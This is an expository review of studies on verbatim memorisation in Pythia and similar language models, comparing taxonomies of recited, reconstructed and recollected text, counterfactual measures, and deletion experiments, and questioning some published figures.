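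That seems right for the path but not for the names. The prefix shows that another package name will follow, and perhaps that the names are in alphabetical order, but not that the last one is "core". The model must have learned which packages exist, either from this file or from related ones. The list of the tribes of Israel has the same problem, since only the "12,000" is predictable from the pattern. A rule that puts the whole sample into one class has to ignore either the regular part or the stored part.

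A measure of compression would give partial credit for such regularity. Prashanth and colleagues calculated one with Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols short codes, so repetitive text needs fewer bits. They used it to help predict memorisation but not to define reconstruction. It would not have replaced the template detector, because the length of a Huffman code depends on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order of the symbols. The numbers from 181 to 202 have the same code length in ascending order as when shuffled.

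These mistakes affect how researchers can use the recollection class. Prashanth and colleagues recommend it to privacy researchers because it should contain text that a model memorised after only a few exposures, possibly including personal information. If the class also contains many functions like mode_custom_6, researchers who judge the privacy risk by its size will overestimate that risk.

### Rare wording or a rare copy of common wording

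The legal samples in the recollection class raise a different problem. One sample, with a duplicate count of 2, lists factors that a court considers in a custody case. It includes "¶70 (b) The wishes of the child", followed by a long clause about the child's guardian and maturity, and then "¶71 (c) The custodial history of the child". The wording sounds like a statute that many judgments would quote, but the paragraph numbers 70 and 71 would belong to one judgment.

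If so, the model could have learned the wording from many other documents and counted from 70 to 71. The sample would then combine recitation and reconstruction, but the rules would still class it as recollection, because the other copies have different paragraph numbers and so aren't exact duplicates, and the legal text changes too much for the sample to count as a template. A passage from the Gospel of Luke with a count of 4 may be a similar case, since the Bible has many translations and different verse numbering systems.

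Prashanth and colleagues note that such samples can look like misclassified recitations. The passages might be common strings whose exact token sequence is rare only because the tokeniser split them in an unusual way. To test this, they counted training sequences that resembled the sample in meaning and had a prefix that differed by only a few characters. Recollection candidates with many such matches were no more likely to be memorised than others, and in some tests they were less likely. Prashanth and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation and conjectured that the model memorises the slight differences between versions.

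Their result could have another explanation, because the edit distance covers only the prefix. Many similar prefixes with different continuations would make each continuation harder to predict, while a near-duplicate of the suffix could still have helped. Dentan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang, Yang and Potts that supports this possibility. Most samples that models in that study seemed to have memorised after a few exposures either had near-duplicates in the training data or followed templates that the rule does not cover.

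### Where boilerplate ends and a pattern begins

Prashanth and colleagues use the word "boilerplate" for both recited and reconstructed text. Their examples of recitation include standard web page text, software licences and liturgy, and they describe reconstruction as completing predictable boilerplate templates. The two categories overlap because a model can learn a pattern in training as well as find one in the prefix.

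Suppose 1,000 companies use the same terms of service and each inserts its own name. A suffix without a company name has about 1,000 duplicates and counts as recitation. The next 32 tokens contain the name, so they may occur only once. They probably also fail the template test, in which case they count as recollection. Yet the model may do almost the same thing in both cases, producing the stored wording and copying the name from the prefix where necessary.

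One could also call this reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues explain that a model may learn a general template and then use it to produce a sequence that never appeared in training. That description fits the terms of service of a 1,001st company. However, their detector only recognises patterns visible within the sample, and someone who has never read a contract could not work out the standard wording of the next clause from the opening.

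The narrower meaning of "reconstruction" is more useful for separating stored from predictable text. A reader who has never seen the Pile can continue "28-63, 28-64", but not a software licence. A model that reproduces the licence must have stored its wording, whether it learned it from one document or from a thousand slightly different ones. If "reconstruction" includes such cases, the term no longer means that the model could have produced the text without storing it.

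The regressions provide evidence that the distinction corresponds to a real difference in the data. An unpredictable prefix was associated with a higher chance of memorisation for recitation and recollection candidates, but not for reconstruction candidates. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prefix often has only one continuation and so identifies the stored text. A predictable prefix may instead be the start of a template, which the model can continue without identifying a particular passage.

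The three classes also helped predict which sequences were memorised. A model with a separate regression for each class was better calibrated and more accurate overall than a single regression for all samples. It also did better than an automatically chosen division into three groups, which used Huffman length first and duplicate count second. However, the search for that division only tested thresholds at the quartiles of each feature, so it may not have tried a boundary near 5 duplicates. The exception was recollection, where the predictor had low precision, meaning that many of the sequences it classified as memorised were not. This would be unsurprising for a class that mixes rare passages, unrecognised templates and variants of common text.

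Prashanth and colleagues also have a more basic reservation about their definition of memorisation. They think that little recitation or reconstruction might count as memorisation under a counterfactual definition, which asks whether a model would do worse on a sequence without that sequence in its training data. A model trained without the exact list from 181 to 202 would probably still complete it. If researchers removed one of the 175 copies of Paul's list of sinners, the model would still learn the Bible passage from the other 174, so the passage would count as "not memorised" even though the model had stored it. The result therefore depends on whether researchers remove one copy or all of them.

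## How the three classes change with model size and training

The rules for sorting text into the three classes don't use the model's internals. The classes would be more informative if changes to the model also affected them differently. A larger model has more parameters to store passages, so it should recite and recollect more. Continuing a list of rising numbers is a general skill, so extra parameters should make little difference once a model has learned it.

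### From 70 million to 12 billion parameters

Prashanth and colleagues sorted the sequences that seven fully trained Pythia models had reproduced. They left out the model with 160 million parameters because its data showed outlier behaviour that might have come from a bug. These are their counts, with shares calculated from them:

| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
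| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 410M | 690,726 (85.2%) | 46,076 (5.7%) | 74,238 (9.2%) |
| 1B | 878,456 (85.0%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
| 1.4B | 887,549 (84.7%) | 49,435 (4.7%) | 111,120 (10.6%) |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 (84.2%) | 52,416 (3.9%) | 161,620 (11.9%) |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

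From the smallest model to the largest, recollection grew 13.5-fold, recitation 4.3-fold and reconstruction 1.8-fold. Almost two thirds of the growth in reconstruction came between 70 and 410 million parameters. From 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, reconstruction rose by 12%, while recollection more than doubled.

In the results of Prashanth and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model reconstructed 89% as many sequences as the largest model, and the 70-million-parameter model reconstructed 55% as many. They conclude that the smallest models continue templates almost as well as the largest, which fits the 1-billion-parameter model but overstates how well the 70-million-parameter model did. Their conclusion is also consistent with a finding by Gould and colleagues that models with as few as 31 million parameters have successor heads.

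The comparison between reconstruction and recollection is the best evidence here that the models continue templates without having stored them. Reconstructed and recollected sequences both have at most 5 duplicates, so the models had similarly few chances to learn them. If the models stored both kinds of text in the same way, the numbers of reconstructed and recollected sequences should have grown at similar rates.

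The curve may also be flat because regular text is easy to compress, which might leave even a small model enough room to store most of the templates it saw. The larger models may also have had few templates left to complete, since the tested text contains a fixed number of them. The counts cannot rule out either possibility, although both are compatible with small models having learned to count.

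Prashanth and colleagues also calculated what share of the candidates in each class a model memorises, separately for code and natural language. They used only samples that a classifier could label with high confidence. For recitation and recollection candidates, the share rose with model size in both kinds of text, but for reconstruction candidates it changed comparatively little. The models memorised a larger share of code than of natural language in every class.

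Other model families show a related shift towards less regular text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran the 32-token test on 20 models from six families, with 300,000 training sequences from each domain. They divided the domains into structural text (such as code and mathematics), semi-structural text (such as legal documents) and free text. Free text rose from 5.5% of memorised sequences in Pythia 1B to 8.6% in Pythia 12B. In OpenLLaMA, it rose from 21.9% at 3 billion parameters to 28.1% at 13 billion.

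These categories differ from the three classes, since most code is not a template. In Pythia, the share of structural text stayed almost constant, at 75.1% and 74.3%, so free text mainly replaced semi-structural text. The results therefore support the general claim that larger models memorise more irregular text, but they do not replicate the flat curve for reconstruction.

### An error in the shares for the largest model

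The shares for the 12-billion-parameter model in the table above differ from the published ones. Prashanth and colleagues report 84.56% for recitation, 4.10% for reconstruction and 11.34% for recollection, but their counts give 83.71%, 2.95% and 13.35%. Their shares for the other six models match their counts.

The printed shares add up to 100%, so a single misprinted share cannot explain why they don't match the counts. A wrong total cannot explain the mismatch either, because the recitation count is 84.56% of about 1.85 million sequences, while the recollection count is 11.34% of about 2.20 million.

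The same final row appears in the results for training time, where it affects a conclusion. Prashanth and colleagues classified the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model reproduced at seven checkpoints:

| Training completed | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Share of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 137,681 | 7,960 | 17,777 | 4.9% |
| 30% | 301,146 | 15,379 | 42,338 | 4.3% |
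| 44% | 489,629 | 23,333 | 72,105 | 4.0% |
| 58% | 710,823 | 31,260 | 109,985 | 3.7% |
| 72% | 999,867 | 38,999 | 156,712 | 3.3% |
| 86% | 1,308,538 | 47,145 | 208,372 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 2.9% (printed as 4.10%) |

They report a sudden increase in reconstruction after 86% of training and conjecture that the model had a breakthrough in generalising more complex templates. The increase appears in the printed shares but not in the counts. The model gained 7,969 reconstructed sequences in the last stretch of training, and between 7,419 and 8,146 in each of the five stretches of equal length before it. A share of 4.10% would have required a gain of about 29,600.

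The counts are more likely to be right than the shares, because they continue the trends across both model size and training time. However, the ICLR 2025 proceedings page for Prashanth and colleagues' paper shows no correction. If the shares came from a later and better count, the 12-billion-parameter counts would be wrong instead. Only a recount from the released data can settle the final split between the classes and whether the late jump happened. EleutherAI's public dataset of memorised sequences, *pythia-memorized-evals*, also contains a second version of the list for the 1-billion-parameter model, so figures for that model may depend on the version used.

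Prashanth and colleagues write that recollection grows from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Based on the counts, the figure for the largest model is 13.35%, which would strengthen the main finding about model size if the counts are right.

The counts also contradict the claim that memorisation grows "sub-linearly" during training. Between the first and last checkpoints, training increased 6.25-fold, while the number of memorised sequences increased 11.5-fold. Growth slowed only in the final stretch. Prashanth and colleagues used the supposed slowdown to argue that a model does not memorise each new sequence with the same fixed probability, but faster-than-linear growth supports that conclusion equally well.

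Their argument about repeated exposure also needs adjusting. They reason that if repetition alone drove memorisation, recitation would be the main source of growth, but its share falls instead. However, the share falls only from 84.3% to 83.7%, and recitation accounts for 84% of the sequences added after the first checkpoint. Repetition could therefore explain most of the growth, but not the more than 230,000 additional recollected sequences.

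The steady rise in reconstruction may not reflect any improvement in the model. Prashanth and colleagues describe the supply of text available for memorisation as growing during training, so each count presumably covers only the text that the model had seen by then. In that case, the counts need to be divided by the amount of training completed:

| Memorised sequences per percentage point of training | At 16% | At 100% |
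|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 8,605 | 15,664 |
| Reconstruction | 498 | 551 |
| Recollection | 1,111 | 2,497 |

On this reading, the model completed templates at 90% of its final rate after about a sixth of its training. Its rate of recollection more than doubled after that point. The pattern is the same as for model size, and would be expected if the model learned to continue simple templates early and then was trained on new ones.

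### Predicting which sequences a model memorises

If the classes reflect different processes, the same feature of a text should have different effects in each class. Prashanth and colleagues compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation across a whole population reverses within its subgroups. They tested for such differences with their logistic regressions, which calculate the probability that Pythia has memorised a sequence as

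P(memorised) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the sequence, such as its duplicate count, the frequency of its rarest token or the perplexity of its prefix. A positive weight w means higher values of the feature are associated with memorisation. Prashanth and colleagues rescaled the continuous features to the same mean and spread, so their weights are comparable.

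Three regressions have three times as many weights as one, so they might have beaten the single regression even if the classes were arbitrary. Prashanth and colleagues included the automatically chosen division into three groups to check for this. Regressions fitted to those groups did only slightly better than the single regression on most measures, so the extra weights alone do not explain the advantage of the intuitive classes.

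The regression for recollection had low precision partly because recollection is rare. Suppose a model has memorised 200 of 100,000 candidates, and a predictor finds 180 of them but also wrongly selects 5% of the rest. It selects 5,170 sequences, of which only 3.5% are memorised. The researchers also weighted the training examples so that memorised and non-memorised sequences counted equally, which tends to make a regression label more sequences as memorised. The low precision means that these features cannot identify which rare passages a model has stored, but it does not show that the recollection class is useless.

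In all three classes, a predictable suffix was strongly associated with memorisation. A surprising prefix also favoured memorisation, except in reconstruction. In reconstruction, a prefix such as "181 182 183" is unsurprising but contains everything a model needs to continue the list.

However, the paper's introduction attributes recitation to low-perplexity prompts, while its detailed results associate recitation with high-perplexity ones. One possible reason is that the regressions include the perplexity of the prefix, the suffix and the whole sequence. The whole-sequence perplexity follows almost entirely from the other two, so the weights show the effect of a surprising prefix only among sequences with similar values for the other measures. Memorised text may have predictable prefixes on average, even if surprising prefixes make recitation more likely among sequences with equally predictable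 suffixes.

The paper's statements about rare tokens also conflict. The detailed results link recollection to the absence of rare tokens, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that models resist producing tokens with a low prior probability. But when discussing earlier work, they seem to say that rare tokens predict recollection.

They also warn that a regression can give a feature a large weight merely because its value hardly varies. They ran additional statistical tests that do not assume linear effects and found significant differences between the classes. These differences are better evidence for treating the classes separately than any single weight.

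### How training preserves or overwrites stored text

Counts at checkpoints show when a model can reproduce a text, but not how each training step affects that ability. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied these effects in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026). For each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they sampled 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences, and equally large control groups of rare and duplicated text that the model had not memorised.

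They filtered out templates and code, so their results do not cover reconstruction. The filter also excludes much of what Pythia memorises, since about three quarters of the memorised sequences in Chen and colleagues' sample were structural text.

Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. The gradient of the loss on a passage gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase that loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Eichin and colleagues broke each change in the loss on a passage into contributions from the different texts in the training batch:

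contribution = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u)

Φ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged over the training step, and ‖Φ‖ measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the parameters. The vector u is the part of the update that comes from one training text, with its sign reversed because training subtracts it. The cosine between Φ and u, or alignment, is positive if this part of the update reduces the loss on the passage, negative if it increases the loss, and zero if it has no effect.

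Self-alignment is the cosine for the effect of a passage on itself. It can be less than 1 because Pythia's training algorithm, AdamW, takes smaller steps for parameters that have recently had large gradients, so the update doesn't exactly follow the passage's own gradient. For example, if a passage's gradient is equal for two parameters, but recent gradients were ten times as large for the second, AdamW moves the second only a tenth as far, and the self-alignment falls to about 0.77.

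In Pythia 1B, self-alignment averaged between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected passages and about 0.18 for both control groups. Training on a passage therefore changed the parameters in a direction that helped reproduce it more when the passage was memorised than when it was not. Eichin and colleagues say this tendency is more than twice as strong for recited as for non-memorised text, but that is true only for the upper part of the 0.3 to 0.4 range.

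Training on other text worked against recited passages more than against the other two classes. The alignment of recited passages with updates from other text was negative from about step 256 of 143,000 and kept falling until the end of training. For recollected and control passages, it stayed close to zero. The effect was concentrated in the lowest four layers, where weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, also worked against recited passages.

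Eichin and colleagues conclude that training on other text constantly overwrites recited passages, so the model needs repeated copies to restore them. In their account, recollected passages survive with few copies because they depend on directions in the parameters that other text hardly affects. Huang, Yang and Potts, however, doubt that models memorise rare passages from so few exposures.

This result may be partly due to how the researchers chose their passages, since they sampled ones that the finished model could reproduce. If other text had overwritten a rare passage, the model could not have reproduced it, and the passage would not have entered the recollected group. The near-zero alignment among the rare passages that survived therefore does not show that rare passages are generally safe from forgetting.

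The alignments come from simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues inserted the sampled passages into a batch of training data at each saved checkpoint instead of tracing the steps at which the model saw them. The Pythia developers did not release AdamW's internal state, so the researchers left out its running average of past gradients and estimated AdamW's scaling from 256 other sequences. They acknowledge that both choices could bias the results.

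Predictability also seems to play a part in recollection. The loss on recollected passages fell below the loss on controls after about 1,000 steps. By then, the model had trained on about 2 billion of the 207 billion tokens in the deduplicated corpus, or 1%. Because the data were in random order, even a passage with five copies had only about a 5% chance of having appeared. For most recollected passages, the early advantage therefore cannot come from training on the exact text. These passages must have been easier to predict, perhaps because the model had trained on near-duplicates or because their wording was more regular.

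This also weakens the claim that much memorisation happens early. At step 10,000, Pythia 1B already correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share for control text. Some of these tokens probably belonged to passages the model had not yet seen.

Each class has only 32 passages, so a few unusual ones can noticeably shift its average. Eichin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish memorised from control passages in Pythia 1B. At step 10,000, it was right 84.4% of the time using the loss alone and 90.6% of the time with the alignment and sensitivity measures added, a difference of eight passages out of 128. Adding the same measures in Pythia 6.9B raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

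The original lists are also hard to reproduce exactly. Across model sizes, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the memorised sequences they sampled. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspect the cause was small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used for the original test. A sequence fails if a single token is wrong, so if each of the 32 tokens had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of the sequences would fail.

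If the same failure rate applied to the 12-billion-parameter model, between 190,000 and 370,000 of its listed sequences would fail a repeated test, several times the number in its reconstruction class. Nobody has shown how the failures divide among the classes, and Eichin and colleagues excluded templates. An error of this size should not change the finding that the classes grow at very different rates, but it might account for a change of one percentage point in a class's share.

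Eichin and colleagues tried to remove the memorised passages from fully trained models. Setting as little as 0.002% of Pythia 1B's parameters to zero stopped it from reproducing any of them, while the loss on control text changed only modestly. With a single attention head in the first layer switched off, the model could reproduce only 6 of the 64 sampled passages. The same search found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

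These experiments do not show that the passages were stored in the parameters the researchers removed. A head in the first layer may process the prefix in a way that later layers need for any exact reproduction, and switching it off also increased the loss on control text by about 0.25. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts argue that verbatim memorisation depends on a model's general language abilities and will be very difficult to isolate from them.

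## Comparing with a model that never saw the text

Researchers can apply the counterfactual definition of memorisation by training a second model on the same data with one text removed. If the second model also completes that text, the first could have completed it without memorising it.

### The difference that one text makes

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as the difference between two averages:

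mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that do not

A(S) is the model that training procedure A produces from training set S, and M measures how well this model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues use per-token accuracy as M, which is the share of positions in x where the model's most probable next token is correct, given the correct preceding text.

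A single pair of models would not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can still differ by chance, and that difference can hide the effect of one text. Training a new pair for every text would also take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore train many models on random subsets of the data. Each text is in some of the subsets and missing from others, so the same models can be used for every text.

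Suppose there are four such models, and that a number list and a rare passage each have 32 tokens to predict:

| Model | Trained on the list? | Correct tokens in the list | Trained on the passage? | Correct tokens in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 32 | No | 12 |
| B | Yes | 32 | Yes | 30 |
| C | No | 31 | Yes | 32 |
| D | No | 32 | No | 10 |

The models trained on the list get 100% of its tokens right, and the other two average 98.4%, so the list scores 0.016. For the passage, the averages are 96.9% and 34.4%, so it scores 0.625. Both texts would count as memorised in the completion test, because model A would pass on the list and model C on the passage.

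Zhang and colleagues applied their test to news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. They took the first 2.1 million documents from each collection and trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of those documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not.

Repetitive templates had low counterfactual scores. Two news articles announced new stock options in the same words, with different companies, dates and prices, and both scored 0.036. The average for news articles should be around 0.165, since the models correctly predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their own training articles and 31.1% in other articles. A report printed in capitals scored 0.65. Repeated text tends to score high on tests of exact reproduction but low on the counterfactual measure. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the counterfactual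 score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

However, a text can score low even if a model could not have guessed it. Nobody could work out the standard wording of the options articles from their opening, but these articles score low because similar ones remain in the training data when one is missing. The number list scores low because a model can count. The test does not distinguish between these two cases. The hardest texts also score low, because even the models trained on them fail to learn them.

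The high scores are hard to apply to Pythia because Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, while Pythia was trained for about one and a half. Memorisation grew with the number of passes, so the same experiment with Pythia's training schedule would probably find less of it.

Accuracy per token can also make a small piece of stored text easy to miss. Suppose a list runs from 28-63 to 28-78 but leaves out 28-74. A model that never saw the list would predict 74 instead of 75, but it could get the other 31 tokens right because it is given the correct text after its mistake. A model that has stored the omission would get all 32 right. The score, which is the difference between the two accuracies, is only 1/32, or about 0.03, even though a model must reproduce the omission to pass the completion test.

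A measure based on probabilities would detect the omission. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count the bits that a model saves when it is used to compress a text, compared with a reference model:

mem(x) = log₂ max(p̂(x), p(x)) − log₂ p(x)

The tested model gives the text probability p̂(x), and the reference model gives it p(x). If both are almost certain of a regular number list, the measure is close to 0 bits. If the reference model gives the unexpected 75 a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tested model is almost certain of it, the measure is about 10 bits. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorisation as a case of their definition where the reference is another model of the same family. However, their own text experiments used a reference model trained on all of the tested model's data and more. Such a model may have stored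 the same text, and the measure would then miss some of the memorisation.

### Rare passages that an earlier checkpoint can complete

With Pythia, researchers can make a similar comparison without training a new model. The order of the training data is public, so they can test a checkpoint saved before the model saw a passage. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts used this approach for passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorised after very few exposures.

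They drew a million random sequences from the deduplicated Pile. About 9,000 contained text that the model could reproduce for at least 32 tokens, given a prompt of up to 32. They selected 2,500 of these, took a 16-token excerpt from each and counted how often it appeared in about a tenth of the training data. Of the excerpts, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences. The researchers sorted the remaining 6%, or about 150 passages, by hand:

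| Pattern | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text with details that the prompt usually supplies | Code that returns and then sets a variable named in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Text that differs from other copies in spacing, punctuation or wording | A quotation of the legal rule on expert testimony |
| Induction | 17% | Repetitions and ordered numbers | Rows of numbers in which each column goes up by one |
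| Composition | 8% | Common patterns, combined in a way that the prompt specifies | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names |

Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that single-exposure memorisation is probably an illusion. When a model seems to have memorised a passage it saw only once, either the count of exposures missed other versions of the passage, or the model could produce the passage without having memorised it.

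Only the induction passages clearly count as reconstruction. The templates and variations, which make up 75% of the group, depend on standard wording or programming conventions that the model must have learned from other documents. They are evidence against memorisation from a single exposure, but the model may still have stored most of their text.

The group also differs slightly from the recollection class. The deduplicated Pile has about 98 million training sequences, so a passage that occurs once per 5 million has about 20 copies. Some passages just below this limit would have more than 5 duplicates and count as recitation under Prashanth and colleagues' rules.

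The evidence from earlier checkpoints is less precise than the percentages. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports in its main text that some passages were not really memorised, because a checkpoint from before they appeared in training could already generate them verbatim. The appendix describes such checkpoints as generating the passage "or a close variant", and a close variant would fail the completion test. The paper doesn't give the number of passages that an earlier checkpoint completed exactly.

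If an earlier checkpoint fails and the final model succeeds, this does not prove storage either, because the final model has had more training and is better at predicting text in general. To isolate the effect of one passage, researchers need two models with the same amount of training.

### A single exposure under controlled conditions

Huang, Yang and Potts created such pairs of models by continuing to train Pythia from a saved checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data. The treatment model received the same data in the same order, but with a few stretches replaced by new passages.

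The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from pages published after the Pile's cutoff date, including news, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and code in new programming languages. They used two search tools to confirm that no passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a shuffled version of each passage by putting its tokens in random order. A model can predict very little of a shuffled passage from its beginning, so it has to store almost everything it reproduces.

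To test a single exposure, the researchers used 16 passages and the checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B at step 80,000 of 143,000. They inserted a passage into the first batch, the group of texts that the model processes in one training step, and trained for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, they prompted the model with all excerpts of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from the passage and recorded the longest exact continuation. They left out any prompt that contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, because the model could have copied them.

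The model memorised less when the passage shared its batch with more text. With 128 sequences in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced the most, about 12 tokens, between 25 and 100 steps after the exposure. For shuffled passages, the figure was about 5 tokens, regardless of model or batch size. The 12 tokens were the longest match from hundreds of prompts, so the model may have guessed some of them.

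Both figures are far below the 32 tokens of the completion test, although several conditions made memorisation easier than in Pythia's original training:

- The passage made up 1/128 of the batch. In the original training, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it would have made up about 1/9,400.
- The learning rate, which determines the size of each update, was about twice as high.
- The researchers started with a fresh optimiser, the algorithm that calculates the updates. They note elsewhere in the paper that this gives the first few batches too much influence, and the passage was in the first batch.

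Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after one exposure. Their evidence supports this well for Pythia at the checkpoint they used. They did not run the single-exposure test on the 12-billion-parameter model or on later checkpoints, and their repeated-exposure experiments show that both larger models and later checkpoints memorise longer stretches. The result therefore does not rule out single-exposure memorisation in much larger models. It also applies only to unfamiliar passages. A model that already knows a text's wording might need only one exposure to learn a single new detail in it.

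In the experiments with repeated exposures, the researchers tested 160-million-parameter checkpoints after 40 exposures and 2.8-billion-parameter checkpoints after 20. The models generally memorised longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000. Predictable text is therefore easier for a model to memorise as well as to guess.

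The pairs of models also show how much of a memorised passage a model can predict without having stored it. For 120 passages that the 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorised, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens without having seen the passages. This is an average over normal and shuffled passages, so the share is probably higher for normal text, and it could be close to 100% for a number list.

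The remaining tokens also depended partly on general abilities. Huang, Yang and Potts copied internal vectors from the treatment model into the control model while both processed the same prompt. The control model could then produce one or two tokens of the memorised passage, but almost never four. They then transferred only the input to an attention or MLP block and let the control model compute the block's output with its own weights. In most layers, this still produced more than half of the single tokens that transferring the block's output could produce. The exceptions were mainly in the lower layers, which probably hold some of the stored information.

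### Deleting passages and training again

The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues starts instead from passages that a model can already complete. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these sequences. They deleted those sequences and trained a new model.

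Besides deleting exact copies, they tried stricter filters that also removed text sharing a shorter run of tokens with any of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Text deleted | Training data kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
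| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Longer sequences did not make much difference. With 50 tokens of prompt and 50 to complete, the new model still completed 43% of the sequences after exact deletion and 0.8% after the ten-token filter.

The sequences that survived exact deletion included many web page templates. One page began with a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and the model continued with the standard questions about the family's crest and coat of arms. The same website has pages for other surnames, so the model could learn the wording from them and copy the name from the prompt. After the five-token filter, mostly simple patterns remained, such as the alphabet and the ten times table.

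Some of the survivors fit neither description. One prompt gave George Washington's term of office and the first part of John Adams's, and the model correctly completed Adams's term and added Jefferson's and Madison's. Another prompt listed the states where a North American plant grows, and the model continued the list in alphabetical order, leaving out Hawaii and Idaho as the original did. Neither continuation can be worked out from its prompt alone, and the filter had removed from the training data every run of five tokens that also appeared in the continuations. The model probably learned the facts from text with different wording or formatting. A model can therefore reproduce a text it has not seen from factual knowledge, even where there is no pattern to continue.

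The 40% is a share of the sequences the first model completed, not of all unseen text. The drop from 100% to 40% may also exaggerate the effect of the deletion, because some sequences would have failed in a second training run anyway. When Liu and colleagues trained twice on the same filtered data, the second model completed only 82% of the sequences the first had completed. In five such runs, the share completed stayed between 40% and 44%, but all five models completed only about 23% of the original sequences in common. A result for one passage from one pair of models is therefore unreliable, as Zhang and colleagues had warned.

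The five-token filter removed 31% of the training data, including much of the text from which a model could learn the patterns. If a sequence contains "A - B - C", for example, the filter deletes this string wherever it occurs. The 1.1% of sequences that survived therefore probably underestimates how many an ordinary model could complete from a pattern alone. The 40% figure overestimates this share because it includes text with many similar copies in the training data.

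Morris and colleagues started with data that had no repeated sequences. In a preliminary experiment, they trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, which the models could learn to predict only by memorising. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same limit applied, the largest Pythia model could store about 43 billion bits, or 0.2 bits for each token in the deduplicated Pile, which is too little to store most of its training text word for word.

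Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token sequences of deduplicated web text and compared how well the models completed these sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. When the training set was very small, the models completed all the training sequences from a 32-token prompt. As the training set grew, the share they completed fell until it almost matched the share for unseen text, which was above zero. The researchers attribute all successful completions at that point to generalisation.

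This result does not apply to recitation, because Morris and colleagues removed repeated text. A model could also store a few frequent passages in full without exceeding an average limit on storage.

### The near-duplicate objection

Cooper and colleagues responded in July 2026 to both papers, which they read as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text they were not explicitly trained on. Their main objection is that the supposedly unseen sequences had near-duplicates in the training data. A model that completes one may have memorised a slightly different copy.

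Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the original data, which supports this objection for the exact filter. They searched for passages within fewer than 20 token edits of six surviving sequences, two from each of the three weaker filters. A quotation of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, appeared on other pages with small differences in punctuation and capitalisation. The drop from 40% to 8% under the 20-token filter also suggests that most of the surviving sequences depended on text that shared long stretches with them.

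In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a text the models had not seen before. In one variant of the experiment, about half of the tokens were random, so no copy contained a long stretch of the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original word for word, although a search for long shared runs of tokens would not have found the source.

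Liu and colleagues do not dispute this explanation. They attribute the surviving sequences to near-duplicates and simple patterns, and report that they did not find a more creative form of generalisation. They mainly conclude that shared runs of tokens are a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data. Their disagreement with Cooper and colleagues is therefore more about how to describe what the models did than about what the models did.

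The objection is also relevant to the work of Morris and colleagues. They describe their deduplication as perfect, but the additional step they report was meant to remove sequences that became identical when cut to 64 tokens, so near-duplicates could have remained. Equal completion rates for training text and unseen text show that training on the exact sequence made little difference on average, but the models may still have learned from similar copies.

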